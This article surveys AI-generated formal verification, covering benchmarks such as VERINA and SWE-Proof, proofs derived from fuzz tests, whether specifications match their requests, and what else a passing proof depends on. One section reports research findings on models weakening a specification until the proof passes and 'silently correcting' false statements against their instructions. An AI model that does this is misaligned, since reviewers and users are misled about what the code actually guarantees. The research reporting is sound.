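For s = [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and k = 2, the right answer is [1, 2, 4, 5]. The tests also include wrong answers that the specification has to reject. [1, 2, 4] is too short, [2, 2, 4, 5] changes an element before position k, and [1, 2, 4, 4] has the wrong element at the end.

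The benchmark scores code, specifications and proofs separately. In each case the model receives the English description and the function's signature, meaning its name and the types of its inputs and output. Code succeeds if it passes the tests, a specification if it agrees with the reference specification, and a proof if Lean accepts it. With one attempt per task, OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model at launch, wrote correct code for 61.4 percent of the 189 tasks, correct specifications for 51.0 percent and valid proofs for only 3.6 percent, or about 7 tasks. When models could revise their proofs up to 64 times using Lean's error messages, the success rate for proofs rose to 22.2 percent.

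A year later, IDS produced verified programs for 176 of the 189 tasks, or 93 percent. The comparison is rough, because o4-mini worked alone and IDS uses several agents. The tasks had also been public since 2025, so the models behind IDS may have seen some of them in training. But Ye and colleagues wrote proofs for only 46 tasks, so the models could not have copied most of the proofs from their work. A memorized proof is still valid, but a system that relied on memory would do worse on new tasks.

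### Why small proofs may not combine

Ordinary programs contain hundreds or thousands of functions that call each other. Verifiers such as Dafny and Verus check each call using only the called function's specification, so that specification has to be strong enough for every caller.

Suppose a shop wants to send a gift to its earliest customer. One function removes the duplicates from a list of customers in order of purchase, and a second returns the first entry of the result. The first function keeps each customer's first entry, and a verifier has accepted it against the postcondition from earlier sections, which allows any order. The program works, but the proof of the second function fails because the postcondition allows any customer to come first.

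To fix this, the model has to revise the function it had already verified. It must add to the postcondition that the values appear in the order of their first copies, and add the same condition to the loop invariant for the part of the list read so far. The old proof is then no longer sufficient. The second function also needs a precondition that the list is not empty. For each function that calls it, the model must either prove that the list has at least one customer or add the same precondition to the calling function.

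Functions can interfere with each other in other ways. If two functions share data, the specification of each must state what it leaves unchanged. Otherwise, when one calls the other, nothing proved about that data before the call can be assumed after it. Proofs that a program ends can also be circular. If f only calls g and g only calls f, one can prove that each ends by assuming that the other does, yet they run forever. A sound verifier therefore requires some quantity to decrease with every call, whichever function makes it.

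With a sound verifier, these mismatches cause proofs to fail, so they add work but don't let incorrect code through. The work can grow quickly with the number of functions. If a model had a 93 percent chance of verifying each function, independently of the others, it would verify every function in a ten-function program 48 percent of the time, and every function in a fifty-function program less than 3 percent of the time. Retrying failed functions raises these figures, but changing one function's specification can lower them again by breaking proofs elsewhere.

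Combining requirements on the same program can also be hard. In experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, Codex and Claude Code usually verified a key-value store against either read-your-writes or monotonic writes alone. When one store had to satisfy both, the two agents combined succeeded in only one of six attempts.

### Repairs to real projects

Most tests of verified code generation use standalone functions. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek et al., 2026) instead adds formal specifications and proofs to all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

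One of the problems is in Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Part of a histogram was cut off because the library computed the chart's limits from a simplified outline with some points missing. The specification describes the smallest box around the full list of points. Every point has to lie inside the box, and each of its four sides has to touch at least one point. Without the first condition, a program could return a box around a single point, and without the second, it could return a box much larger than needed.

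The repaired code calls an existing function, `sampledVertices`. Verifying that function would also require verifying everything it calls, which Ma and colleagues found quickly exceeds what automated verifiers can handle. They therefore assume that the function returns exactly the points in the list when told to keep all points. They call such an assumption an axiom. An agent drafts each axiom, and a fuzzer runs the real function on many inputs to look for a violation. The axioms have passed these tests, but nobody has proved them, so the 500 proofs about repairs do not prove that any whole project is correct.

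A second gap between the proof and the project is the programming language. The projects are in Python, but of the three verification tools Ma and colleagues use, only Nagini checks Python, and the code must have declared types. Velvet and Lean check code in their own languages, so a model translates the verified code back into Python. Software then compares the translation with the project's real repaired function on at least 100,000 inputs. Ma and colleagues consider the translation the least reliable step. They also require that the original, faulty code fail verification, and that small, deliberate changes to the correct code usually make it fail too.

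They then tested Claude Opus 4.8 with different kinds of help. An agent could run the project's existing tests but never saw the hidden tests that decided whether its patch passed. The ranges cover the three verification tools:

| What the agent had | Passed the hidden tests | Also passed a stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| Problem report and project only | 85.0% | 58.2% |
| The same, and had to write its own formal specification | 83.8–85.6% | 84.0–85.4% |
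| The places to change | 88.2% | not measured |
| The places to change, and had to write its own formal specification | not measured | 89.6–92.0% |
| A correct formal specification | 94.0–96.2% | 93.6–95.0% |
| A correct specification in structured English | 97.8% | 80.0% |

The stricter check differs by row. For agents with a formal specification, a verifier had to accept the code, and at least two of three models had to agree that the submitted patch matched it. For the first and last rows, a model wrote new tests to look for an input on which the agent's patch and the developers' patch behaved differently.

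Without help, the agent passed the hidden tests on 425 of the 500 tasks, and 134 of those passing patches (32 percent) behaved differently from the developers' patch on some input. Ma and colleagues report this as 26.8 percent, a share of all 500 tasks. The 32 percent is higher than the 19.8 percent of passing patches that Yu and colleagues rejected with stronger tests. But a difference from the developers' patch is not always a mistake, since a problem report can leave some behavior open, as the one about Django's database password did.

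A correct formal specification raised the agent's success on the hidden tests by about ten points. Roughly three of these points came from learning which functions to change, since that information alone raised the rate to 88.2 percent. Most of the rest probably came from learning what the repaired code had to do. The model that wrote the specifications had seen the developers' patch and the hidden tests, so its specifications define behavior that the problem report leaves open. Ma and colleagues screened them for hints about how to write the fix, but any good specification describes what the fix must achieve. An English version raised success on the hidden tests even more than the formal ones did, so the agent benefited more from the information than from the notation.

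Ma and colleagues conclude that only formal specifications close the gap between passing tests and being correct, because the English version fell to 80.0 percent on the stricter check while the formal versions hardly fell. The comparison is not quite fair, because a patch can differ from the developers' patch in ways the formal specification allows. Any such difference failed a patch in the English group but not in the formal group. Running the same search for differences on both groups would show how much of the gap is real. The formal group also has proofs that, unlike any search, cover every input, provided the axioms hold and the verified code matches the patch.

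An agent that had to write its own specification did no better than one that wrote none. It nearly always verified its code against that specification, but this is weak evidence that the code is correct if the specification is poor. In a separate test, a panel of models accepted only 56 percent of the specifications that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote from the problem report and the project. The most common fault, in 42.5 percent of them, was describing too few of the functions involved, so the rest of the repair could be wrong without affecting the proof.

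This may explain a result that Ma and colleagues do not emphasize. When the agent already knew which functions to change, writing a specification and verifying the code against it raised its success rate from 88.2 percent to an average of 91.1 percent, even though the scoring was stricter. The difference is only about 15 tasks, but it fits the pattern of agents describing individual functions well while often missing some of the relevant ones.

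The method also works for larger changes. Tasks in SWE-bench Pro add or modify an average of nine functions and 146 lines, compared with two functions and 14 lines in SWE-bench Verified. Ma and colleagues built complete formal versions of 242 of the 266 Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro with all three tools. Most of the others only rename or move code, so there is nothing to write in a postcondition about outputs.

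As with VERINA, the tasks are public, so a model may have seen some of the repairs in training.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

In October 2026, the company Theorem and Anthropic announced a much larger project. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzzing open-source software (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

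To fuzz a library, someone first has to write a small program, called an entry point, that takes a sequence of bytes and passes it to the library. For a library that reads images, the entry point might try to decode the bytes as an image.

The project automatically converted these tests into formal specifications, as OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes. A fuzzer runs an entry point p on particular inputs d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on. The theorem replaces them with a variable that stands for any input:

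∀d, size(d) < 64 MB ⟹ p exits normally when it runs on d

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) specifies that a normal exit excludes crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions. A memory-safety error occurs when a program accesses memory it should not, such as by reading past the end of an array. An assertion is a check in the code that stops the program if a condition is false. Claude proved theorems ruling out these failures for 239 entry points.

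The number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of testing could cover a noticeable share of them. Suppose a program crashes only if eight particular bytes of its input have one exact value. A tester who tried a million random inputs per second would need more than half a million years, on average, to find the crash. Fuzzers do better than random testing, but they aren't guaranteed to find it. A proof has to cover the branch of the program that leads to the crash, however rarely an input takes it.

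Turning tests into theorems also avoids the step at which agents did badly in SWE-Proof. No model had to work out what each library was for, because the people who wrote the fuzz tests had already decided what to run and which failures to look for. But the theorem requires no more of the code than the test did.

How much the theorem guarantees depends on the assertions. For example, an entry point might read a list from its input and call a function to remove the duplicates. If the entry point does nothing more, a function that just returns the list unchanged (`return a;`) satisfies the theorem. If it also asserts that the result has no repeats and contains exactly the values in the original list, the theorem amounts to functional correctness for every list that fits in the input. So a programmer who can't write logical formulas could still write a strong specification as a test with good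 assertions.

### Proofs about compiled programs

Claude's proofs are about the machine instructions that a compiler produced for RISC-V, a type of processor, so the libraries' developers did not have to rewrite anything in a language designed for verification, and a compiler mistake could not go undetected. Claude also had to deal with a whole compiled program as a result, not just a function of a few lines.

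OpenNET reports a total of about 180 million lines of Rocq, or 900 times the length of the seL4 proof. A program with 18,000 instructions took around 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction. The seL4 proof had 23 lines per line of C, and a line of C usually becomes several instructions, so Claude's proofs are considerably longer for the same amount of source code. Proofs this long would have been impractical for people to write, but length matters less when a model writes the proof and a small kernel checks it.

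The length of a proof is also a poor measure of how much it proves. The seL4 team proved that the kernel meets a detailed formal specification. Claude proved something much weaker about each library, but did so for 123 libraries that people already use. Claude's project therefore shows that models can produce proofs on a scale that would be impractical for any team of specialists, but not that verifying another seL4 would now be 900 times as easy.

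Some of the theorems were false at first because the libraries had bugs. OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a vulnerability in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Certain inputs caused the program to write past the end of a block of memory. Others were mistakes in logic. Anthropic says some of the bugs had gone unnoticed for years.

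A program that can crash on an allowed input does not satisfy the theorem, so where Claude had to repair such a bug first, the proof covers only the repaired version. For many users the bug fixes may be more useful than the proofs, because a fix helps everyone who installs it, whatever processor they use.

### What the theorems leave out

The theorems do not establish that the libraries do what their users want. An image library could decode every picture upside down, and the proof would still succeed if the library exited normally and its entry points contained no assertion about the picture.

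They also cover only what the entry points do. A library may have hundreds of functions, but a fuzz test calls only a few, in a fixed order and with fixed settings. Another program that calls the same functions in a different order may crash. The problem of combining proofs arises here too, because the theorem describes the entry point and the library together as one complete program, so other callers have no specification to rely on.

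The theorem applies to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. According to OpenNET, the model leaves out three sources of trouble: programs that run several threads at once, dynamic linking (loading shared code when a program starts) and hardware faults. Most laptops and servers have other types of processor. Compiling the same library for one of them produces different instructions, which the proof does not cover.

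Two other parts of the project addressed more than crashes. In one, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a widely used method of compressing data, conforms to its published standard, RFC 1950. This is a claim about what the code does, and it was possible because a precise description already existed. That description is in English, so the theorem is about a formal version of it.

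In the other, Claude wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of the Python language and used Verus to prove that, for all programs, it follows a formal description of the behavior of CPython, the standard implementation of Python. The proof can't establish that the description matches CPython itself, so the researchers also ran a sample of more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both the interpreter and CPython. The results agreed in 99.95 percent of cases and differed for about 850 programs, which OpenNET reports were known edge cases.

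Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a machine-checked proof about a complete program for 64-bit x86, the type of processor in most PCs and servers. The proof covers everything the program does as a Linux process, including the code it uses from glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. Leip believes it is the first published proof of this kind. The x86 instruction set is harder to model than RISC-V. The two security companies behind the project use leading language models guided by human experts. They aim to build a framework that others can reuse, so that proofs about other programs don't each need a new model of the processor.

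## Who checks that the formal specification says what was meant?

Suppose a shop asks a model to remove the duplicates from its customer list. The model writes a formal specification that requires only that the result have no repeats, and a program that always returns an empty list. A sound verifier accepts the program because an empty list has no repeats, even though the program drops every customer.

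The verifier can't detect the problem because it never receives the request. Someone or something else has to check that the specification is faithful, meaning that it matches the request's meaning. That check makes sense only once the person has settled any ambiguity in the request, so the examples below assume each request has one clear meaning.

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, define faithfulness through pairs of inputs and outputs. Let R be the set of pairs (x, y) such that the request allows output y for input x, and let S be the set of pairs that the formal specification allows. The specification is faithful if

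S = R

The shop's specification is not faithful, because S contains the input [2, 3, 1, 3] paired with the output [], and R does not.

### Too strict or too loose

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues use a search problem to illustrate the possible faults. Given a sorted array and a number k, the program must return the leftmost position of k, counting from 0, or −1 if k does not occur.

| Fault | What the specification requires | What goes wrong |
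|---|---|---|
| Precondition too strict | Each number is larger than the one before | Excludes [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], which is sorted |
| Precondition too loose | The array has the stated length | Allows [3, 2, 3], which is not sorted |
| Postcondition too strict | The result is a position of k | Rejects −1 when k does not occur |
| Postcondition too loose | The result is any position of k, or −1 if there is none | Accepts position 3 for k = 20 in the first array, though 20 first occurs at position 1 |

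A precondition that is too loose or a postcondition that is too strict is usually discovered because the proof fails. Binary search doesn't work on unsorted arrays, and no program can return a position of k when k is absent. A precondition that is too strict or a postcondition that is too loose is more dangerous, because the proof can still succeed. If the precondition excludes arrays with repeated numbers, the program may return anything for them. If the postcondition accepts any position of k, the proof covers every sorted array, but the program may still return wrong answers.

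Missing guarantees are easy to overlook when the remaining conditions look thorough. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that must return the shortest list in a collection. The generated specification required the result to be as short as the shortest list, but did not require it to come from the collection. Given a collection containing [1, 2] and [3], the specification would have accepted [9].

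In the extreme case, no input satisfies the precondition or every output satisfies the postcondition. The specification is then vacuous, and any program meets it. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes attempts to filter such cases out of machine-written Lean translations of theorems. One file compiled even though it defined "congruent number", a concept from number theory, as `True`. After the developers added a check against this, they got a file with a correct definition but no theorem, and later one with half of the theorem missing, and both of these also compiled.

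A specification can also become vacuous because a variable has the wrong domain. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) took a correct reasoning step about a number x with 3ˣ = 5 and made it false by changing a 45 to 51. They then gave the false step to Kimina, a model trained to translate mathematics into Lean. Kimina declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5 (the real solution is about 1.46), so the translated claim had an impossible premise. A statement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is impossible, so the false claim became provable. When Kimina translated the original step, it correctly declared x to be a real number. A software specification can have the same fault, for example if it stores prices in whole dollars and then assumes that a price equals 4.99.

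### Models that write their own specifications

Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, measured how often such faults matter when one model writes both the specification and the code. Their benchmark, VeriCodeBench, has 400 problems, 100 each in C, Java, Rust and Python. The model receives a short description and the function's signature, then writes a formal specification and a program, in that order. A verifier for the program's language checks the program against the specification. If the check fails, the model may revise the program but not the specification.

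To test whether a specification covers the whole requirement, Qian and colleagues compare it with a list of conditions that people wrote for each problem. A guarantee g on the list counts as covered if some combination of the model's clauses implies it:

c₁ ∧ … ∧ cₖ ⟹ g

A solver looks for a case in which the clauses are true and g is false. If it proves there is none, the specification covers g. For the duplicates problem, the list could contain "no repeats" and "same values". If the model wrote only the first, the solver could find the input [1] with the output []. This output has no repeats, but it doesn't have the same values as the input. The specification would cover one of the two conditions.

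For preconditions, the implication is reversed, so a listed precondition p must imply the model's clauses. If the problem allows lists with at least one element but the model's clauses require at least two, the list [7] satisfies p but not the clauses, and the model gets no credit.

This test can miss an extra assumption, because it needs only some of the model's clauses to match. Suppose a model states both guarantees for the duplicates problem and adds the precondition that the input list is empty. By the definition above, the specification covers both guarantees, yet a program that always returns an empty list meets it. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that full coverage does not rule out an overly restrictive specification. The test can also score a specification too low, since it gives no credit for clauses it can't parse.

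Across four models and four languages, an average of 71 percent of the programs passed verification, but only about 44 percent passed with a specification that covered the whole requirement. So for more than a third of the verified programs, the proof covered only part of what the user had asked for. In one Python problem, a function had to return x if a flag was true and y otherwise. Claude Sonnet 5's first specification covered only the case where the flag was true, so a program could have returned anything when the flag was false and still passed verification.

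These are the averages over the four models when each wrote its specification and code in one attempt:

| Language | Verified | Verified, with the whole requirement covered |
|---|---|---|
| C | 56.3% | 16.8% |
| Java | 81.5% | 47.0% |
| Rust | 71.8% | 49.0% |
| Python | 74.5% | 63.0% |

The problems differ between languages, so the table is not a fair comparison of the languages. But a model has more to leave out of a C specification, which often has to describe memory as well as values, including which pointers are valid, whether two of them refer to the same place, and what the function leaves unchanged.

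When DeepSeek V3.2 could revise its C programs using the verifier's error messages, the number that passed rose from 34 to 60 out of 100, but the number that also covered the whole requirement rose only from 8 to 11. Revising a program to meet its specification doesn't add missing conditions to that specification.

Qian and colleagues also tried to improve the specifications. They had the model list every condition in the description, translate the list into logic and review the result. On average, the specifications then covered 78 percent of the conditions, up from 72 percent, but the share of programs that passed verification fell from 71.0 to 65.6 percent. A more complete specification gives the model more to prove. For Kimi-K2.7-Code on the Rust problems, coverage rose from 70 to 76 percent while the number of verified programs fell from 91 to 60. This change would look like a failure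 on a benchmark that counts only verified programs. When better specifications were combined with repair, 49.1 percent of the programs met both criteria.

The models did much better when experts supplied the specification. With repair, Claude Sonnet 5 verified 391 of the 400 programs against the experts' specifications, which cover the whole requirement by construction. When it wrote its own specifications, using the improved method and repair, it met both conditions on only 262. Part of the gap comes from the short descriptions, which leave implicit some details that the experts' specifications settle.

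Verification rates alone can hide this difference completely. Kimi-K2.7-Code verified 91 of the 100 Rust programs in one attempt, whether it used its own specifications or the experts'. With its own specifications, however, only 57 programs both verified and covered the requirement. Two of its programs passed under its own specifications but failed under the experts' because the experts required proof that a multiplication could not overflow.

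### How often the translation is faithful

Wang, Jiang and colleagues ran four systems with older models, such as GPT-4o, on 762 Rust tasks. Verus accepted 7,081 of the results that contained the required function. The researchers then checked whether each specification was non-vacuous, whether it classified example inputs and outputs correctly, and whether Verus could prove it equivalent to a reference specification. Only 42.3 percent passed all three checks.

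The other 57.7 percent were not necessarily wrong. In many cases the only evidence against a specification was that Verus could not prove the equivalence, and a failed proof attempt doesn't establish a difference. About 24 percent of the accepted results had firmer evidence against them, usually a concrete example that the specification got wrong. Only 104 of the 7,081 had a vacuous precondition or postcondition, so checking only for vacuity would miss most of the faults.

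The reference specifications contain mistakes too. Wang, Jiang and colleagues selected 61 suspicious ones for review and found probable defects in 36. One reference for finding the smallest number in an array did not require the result to be in the array. Eleven generated specifications correctly required this, so they failed the comparison with the reference. After the researchers repaired the reference, Verus proved ten of the eleven equivalent to it.

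Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues avoided references by using 581 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming competitions. The site has tests for each problem, and competitors add inputs designed to break each other's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that gave the right verdict on every test for 77.8 percent of the problems. GPT-5.3-Codex did so for 57.8 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1 percent. A model that could write the program could not always write the specification. On 187 problems where GPT-5.3-Codex's specification was wrong, it wrote a correct Python program for 153.

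Translating mathematics into Lean poses a similar problem. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on 227 statements from university textbooks. An agent based on GPT-5.2 produced Lean code that compiled for 87.2 percent of the statements, but the two models judging the translations, GPT-5.2 itself and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed that the translation was faithful for only 57.7 percent. The other 67 translations that compiled were rejected, and human reviewers confirmed 54 of those rejections.

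Newer models make far fewer mistakes on this task. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had one attempt per statement, and 83 percent of each model's translations compiled and passed GPT-5.2's check for faithfulness. GPT-5.2 rejected another 54 translations that compiled, but a closer review by two newer models found real errors in only 4 of them. The true error rate could be higher, since nobody gave the accepted translations this closer review, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. Textbook statements are also usually more exact than requests for software.

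### Changing the specification until the proof passes

*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out that when a proof fails, it is often unclear whether the specification is wrong or the prover is too weak. A model that may edit the specification can then weaken the specification to make the proof pass. In *From Natural Language to Verified C*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn that repeated repairs can weaken a specification until it no longer captures the intended behavior. Their system therefore compares the specification with the requirement after the proof passes. It rejects specifications with no substantive content from the requirement, but it may accept one that captures only part of the requirement.

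Even error messages about syntax and types can lead a system to change the meaning of the text it translates. Zhang and colleagues found that giving their agent Lean's messages raised the share of translations that compiled by 49 percentage points on average, but the share accepted as faithful by only 27. *LeanSide* (2026), a system that helps students write proofs, translates each of their steps into Lean. Experts judged 18 of 1,038 correct steps to be unfaithfully translated, compared with 22 of 117 incorrect ones. Sometimes a student's mistake prevented the Lean statement from compiling, and the system corrected the mistake, although its instructions were to preserve the student's meaning.

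Cornish and colleagues call this silent correction. They made false versions of 12,784 reasoning steps and used an automatic prover to check whether the Lean translations were provable. All four specialized translation models they tested often turned false steps into provable statements. On the three harder sets of problems, the model that was best at translating correct steps also did this most often, probably because its developers had trained it to produce correct Lean proofs. General models such as Claude Opus 4.7 did it much less.

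For code, the greatest danger is a specification that copies a bug. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave models a requirement together with a C program that might be wrong, and asked for a formal specification. If the program is wrong, a faithful specification should make the proof fail. The table shows what happened with 903 wrong programs, all written by people for programming competitions:

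| Generated specification | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, and the proof fails | 222 | 235 | 219 |
| Unfaithful, but the proof fails anyway | 103 | 156 | 109 |
| Follows the bug, and the proof passes | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Too weak to expose the bug, and the proof passes | 35 | 6 | 33 |
| Could not be classified | 82 | 303 | 116 |
| Invalid syntax | 413 | 176 | 390 |

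Each model wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the programs. The figure may be too low for GPT-5.5, because its specifications were often too complex to classify automatically. The automatic classification also agreed only moderately with human judgments, and the researchers had turned off the models' extended reasoning.

Between 4 and 9 percent of the wrong programs passed verification. The rate is low partly because the models rarely proved anything about complicated programs. Among programs without branches or loops, which are the easiest to prove, 29 of 72 wrong ones passed with GPT-5.4-mini's specifications. If models get better at proofs without writing more accurate specifications, more wrong programs could pass.

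One of the correct programs shows how copying the code into the specification makes the proof easier. The program must compute the number of cells at step n in a shape that starts as one cell and grows at each step by all the cells next to it. It returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it wrote a specification that required the result to be 2n(n − 1) + 1, and the verifier accepted it immediately. When it was also given the requirement, it defined the number of cells step by step, and the verifier could not automatically prove that the formula matches this definition. The accepted proof establishes only that the program computes the formula in its code. A completed proof for the second specification would establish that the formula follows from the way the shape grows.

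Up to three rounds of repair, with a model judging whether the specification already matched the requirement, gave mixed results. On the wrong programs, the share of faithful specifications rose from 25 to 29 percent across all three models. GPT-5.5 did best after the first round, then got worse because it kept changing specifications that were already right.

### Comparing one text with another

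One remedy is to look for contradictions between texts that should agree. Clover, which Sun, Sheng and colleagues presented in 2024, compares the code, its English description and its formal annotations. It can reveal a weak specification by reconstructing code from the specification and comparing it with the original. If the specification requires only "no repeats", a model given nothing else may well write a program that returns an empty list, and a single test will show that it differs from the original. But if the function is named `remove_duplicates`, the model may infer the missing condition from the name and write the usual program, in which case the comparison won't reveal the gap.

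Agreement between a model's texts also proves little if they share a misreading of the request, which can happen when the same model writes both the code and the tests. Comparing the specification with the user's own words is a better test than comparing the model's texts with each other.

A model can also translate the formal specification back into English for the user to read. The user can then notice a mistake without knowing any logic, unless the second translation hides it. For example, if the specification says only that "the result has no repeats", a model might translate this as "removes the duplicates", which sounds like the original request. *LeanSide* translates in both directions, and its translations back to English were fairly reliable. Of the 40 steps experts judged unfaithful, only four involved an error in that direction.

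Developers can ask a model, instead of the user, to judge whether the specification matches the request. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own specifications, and it approved 49 of 191 that failed at least one test. A different model may do better, but Zhang and colleagues note that different models' errors are correlated.

Judges also become less useful as specifications improve. Suppose a share e of specifications is unfaithful, the judge approves a share m of the unfaithful ones, and it rejects a share f of the faithful ones. Zhang and colleagues calculate the share of rejections that are justified as

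e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

Suppose a checker misses 10 percent of unfaithful specifications and wrongly rejects 10 percent of faithful ones. If 30 percent of the specifications are unfaithful, 79 percent of its rejections are justified. If only 1 percent are unfaithful, 8 percent of its rejections are justified, and a developer would have to review about twelve rejections to find one real mistake. People who see that many false alarms may stop reading them.

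### Trying the specification on examples

A formal specification can be tested much like a program. The tester supplies an input and an output and checks whether the specification accepts the pair. Specifications in Verus are not normally executable, so Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues extended a tool that turns them into ordinary Rust code.

The examples used to check a specification must include wrong outputs and invalid inputs. A postcondition that is always true accepts every correct output, so testing it with a wrong output is the only way to find the fault. If Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues had tested only whether specifications accept valid inputs and correct outputs, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6 percent instead of 57.8 percent.

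Each wrong example should also break just one condition. For the duplicates problem with the input [2, 3, 1, 3], the output [2, 2] contains a repeat and leaves out two values. A specification that lacks the "same values" condition still rejects this output because of the repeat, so the example does not reveal the gap. The output [2, 3] would reveal it, because its only fault is the missing 1. The output [2, 3, 1, 3] tests only whether the specification forbids repeats. Wang, Jiang and colleagues found this weakness in their own examples, where some invalid inputs broke several preconditions at once.

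To measure what examples can catch, they made 943 small changes to specifications that matched their references. The examples exposed 82 percent of the changes, but none of the 72 that made a postcondition stricter, because the programs that had produced the correct example outputs also met the stricter condition. For instance, if the specification wrongly required the first copy of each value to stay in place, and all the examples came from a program that keeps first copies, no example would conflict with it. The program would still be acceptable to the user, but a later version that sorted the result would needlessly fail verification.

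Passing the examples is useful but limited evidence that a specification says what was meant. In *VerusEval*, Verus could prove equivalence to the reference for only 63 percent of the accepted specifications that passed every available example.

Users who can't read the logical formulas in a formal specification can still judge examples of what it allows. A system could find an unexpected input-output pair that the specification allows and ask, "May the program return an empty list for [2, 3, 1, 3]?" Choosing the right pair to ask about is difficult because a specification usually allows infinitely many.

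### A specification that the user can read

Astrogator, a system by Councilman and colleagues, has the user read and confirm the formal specification. It works with Ansible, a language for configuring computers, and writes each specification in a formal query language that resembles English. The queries use the same concepts as the user's request, such as installing a package or creating a file. Once the user confirms that the query matches what they meant, a verifier checks the generated code against it.

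Reading the query takes much less knowledge than reading the code. To install the Python package numpy for the whole system, a program has to use different tools and package names on different versions of Linux. On Debian, the package is called `python3-numpy`, and Python's own installer does not work for system-wide installation. Models often got these details wrong. In another task, a program had to replace the line beginning with `key=` in a settings file, but some generated programs searched for any line beginning with `key`, so they could also overwrite the setting `keys`. A user can easily confirm "install numpy" or "set this variable" without knowing these details.

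On the 21 tasks, the verifier confirmed 83 percent of the correct programs and identified 92 percent of the incorrect ones. A guarantee would require it to accept none of the remaining 8 percent. The query can also leave out something the user cares about. For example, "Create a file at this path" does not mention the file's contents, its owner or who may read it, and a user who wasn't thinking about these details may confirm the query anyway.

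The approach depends on a small domain with familiar concepts. Someone has to design the query language and describe in advance what each operation does on each system. Councilman and colleagues doubt that their verification method would work for all programming languages.

### Is a specification easier to review than code?

People who favor verified code often argue that a reviewer needs to read only the specification, which is shorter and simpler than the program. This is true of the duplicates example. Its specification has two conditions, which stay the same if a programmer adds a set and a second loop to make the code faster. The reviewer can also skip the loop invariants and other hints, because the verifier checks them.

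For other programs, the specification is as long as the code or longer. The cell-counting function is one line of code, but GPT-5.5's specification based on the requirement needed a recursive definition, a theorem connecting it to the formula, a precondition and a postcondition. In a verified binary search that Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues print in full, the specification is about as long as the executable code. Few users could check the 1,018 lines of new specifications for the key-value stores that IDS built.

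Even a short formal specification can be hard to check. One textbook statement that Zhang and colleagues used is that a nonempty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The Lean translation looks almost identical to the English. But Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so a set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition without containing the identity. Three human reviewers rated the translation's faithfulness 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. The reviewer who gave it a 10 may have read every symbol correctly but not known about the convention.

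A specification is easiest to review when the result is simpler to describe than the method of computing it. For example, "the same values in ascending order" completely describes the result of sorting, however complicated the method. A program that looks up postage in a table of 200 prices is harder to review, because its specification has to contain the same 200 prices. If the model copied one of them wrongly into both the specification and the code, the proof will still succeed. Finding the mistake requires someone to compare the prices with the post office's list.

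## What else must be trusted when a proof passes?

Suppose someone has checked all 200 postage prices against the post office's list, so the specification is right, and a verifier has accepted the program. A customer can still pay the wrong postage if the verifier has a bug, the compiler mistranslated the program, or the scale sent the wrong weight. The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to hold for the running program. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, traces the idea to John Rushby, who argued in 1981 that the security of a whole system can depend on one part of it working correctly. For verified software, the trusted base includes some things that are never run, such as the mathematical description of a processor.

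### Proofs about a copy of the program

Verifiers such as Dafny and Verus check the code that the programmer will compile. Other proofs are about a formal model, a simplified version of the program written in a language better suited to proofs. Engineers often model distributed systems, which run on several computers and are hard to verify in full. They describe the system in the language TLA+, and the tool TLC explores the states it can reach. The results apply to the real system only if the model matches it.

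SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA* describes how a research team asked Claude for a TLA+ model of etcd, a database that uses an algorithm called Raft to keep its copies on different computers in agreement. The result had valid syntax and ran in TLC, TLA+'s model checker. But it was essentially the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper and had little to do with etcd, so any theorem proved about it would have been about the textbook algorithm.

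The team then built a benchmark, SysMoBench, from eleven real systems. It checks whether a generated formal model has valid syntax, runs, conforms to the real system, and has the properties the system should have. To test conformance, the software records real runs and cuts them into single steps, each with the state before, the action and the state after. TLC then checks whether the formal model allows each step. In May 2026, leading language models scored close to 100 percent on syntax but averaged about 46 percent on conformance and 41 percent on the required properties.

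Claude Sonnet made two mistakes in its formal model of ZooKeeper, a program whose servers elect a leader by exchanging votes. When a server changes its vote, ZooKeeper overwrites the old one, but the formal model kept both, so it could reach states that the real system never enters. When a message arrives from a later round of voting, ZooKeeper advances its round counter and then processes the message. The formal model could not process such messages at all, so it left out something that happens in every election.

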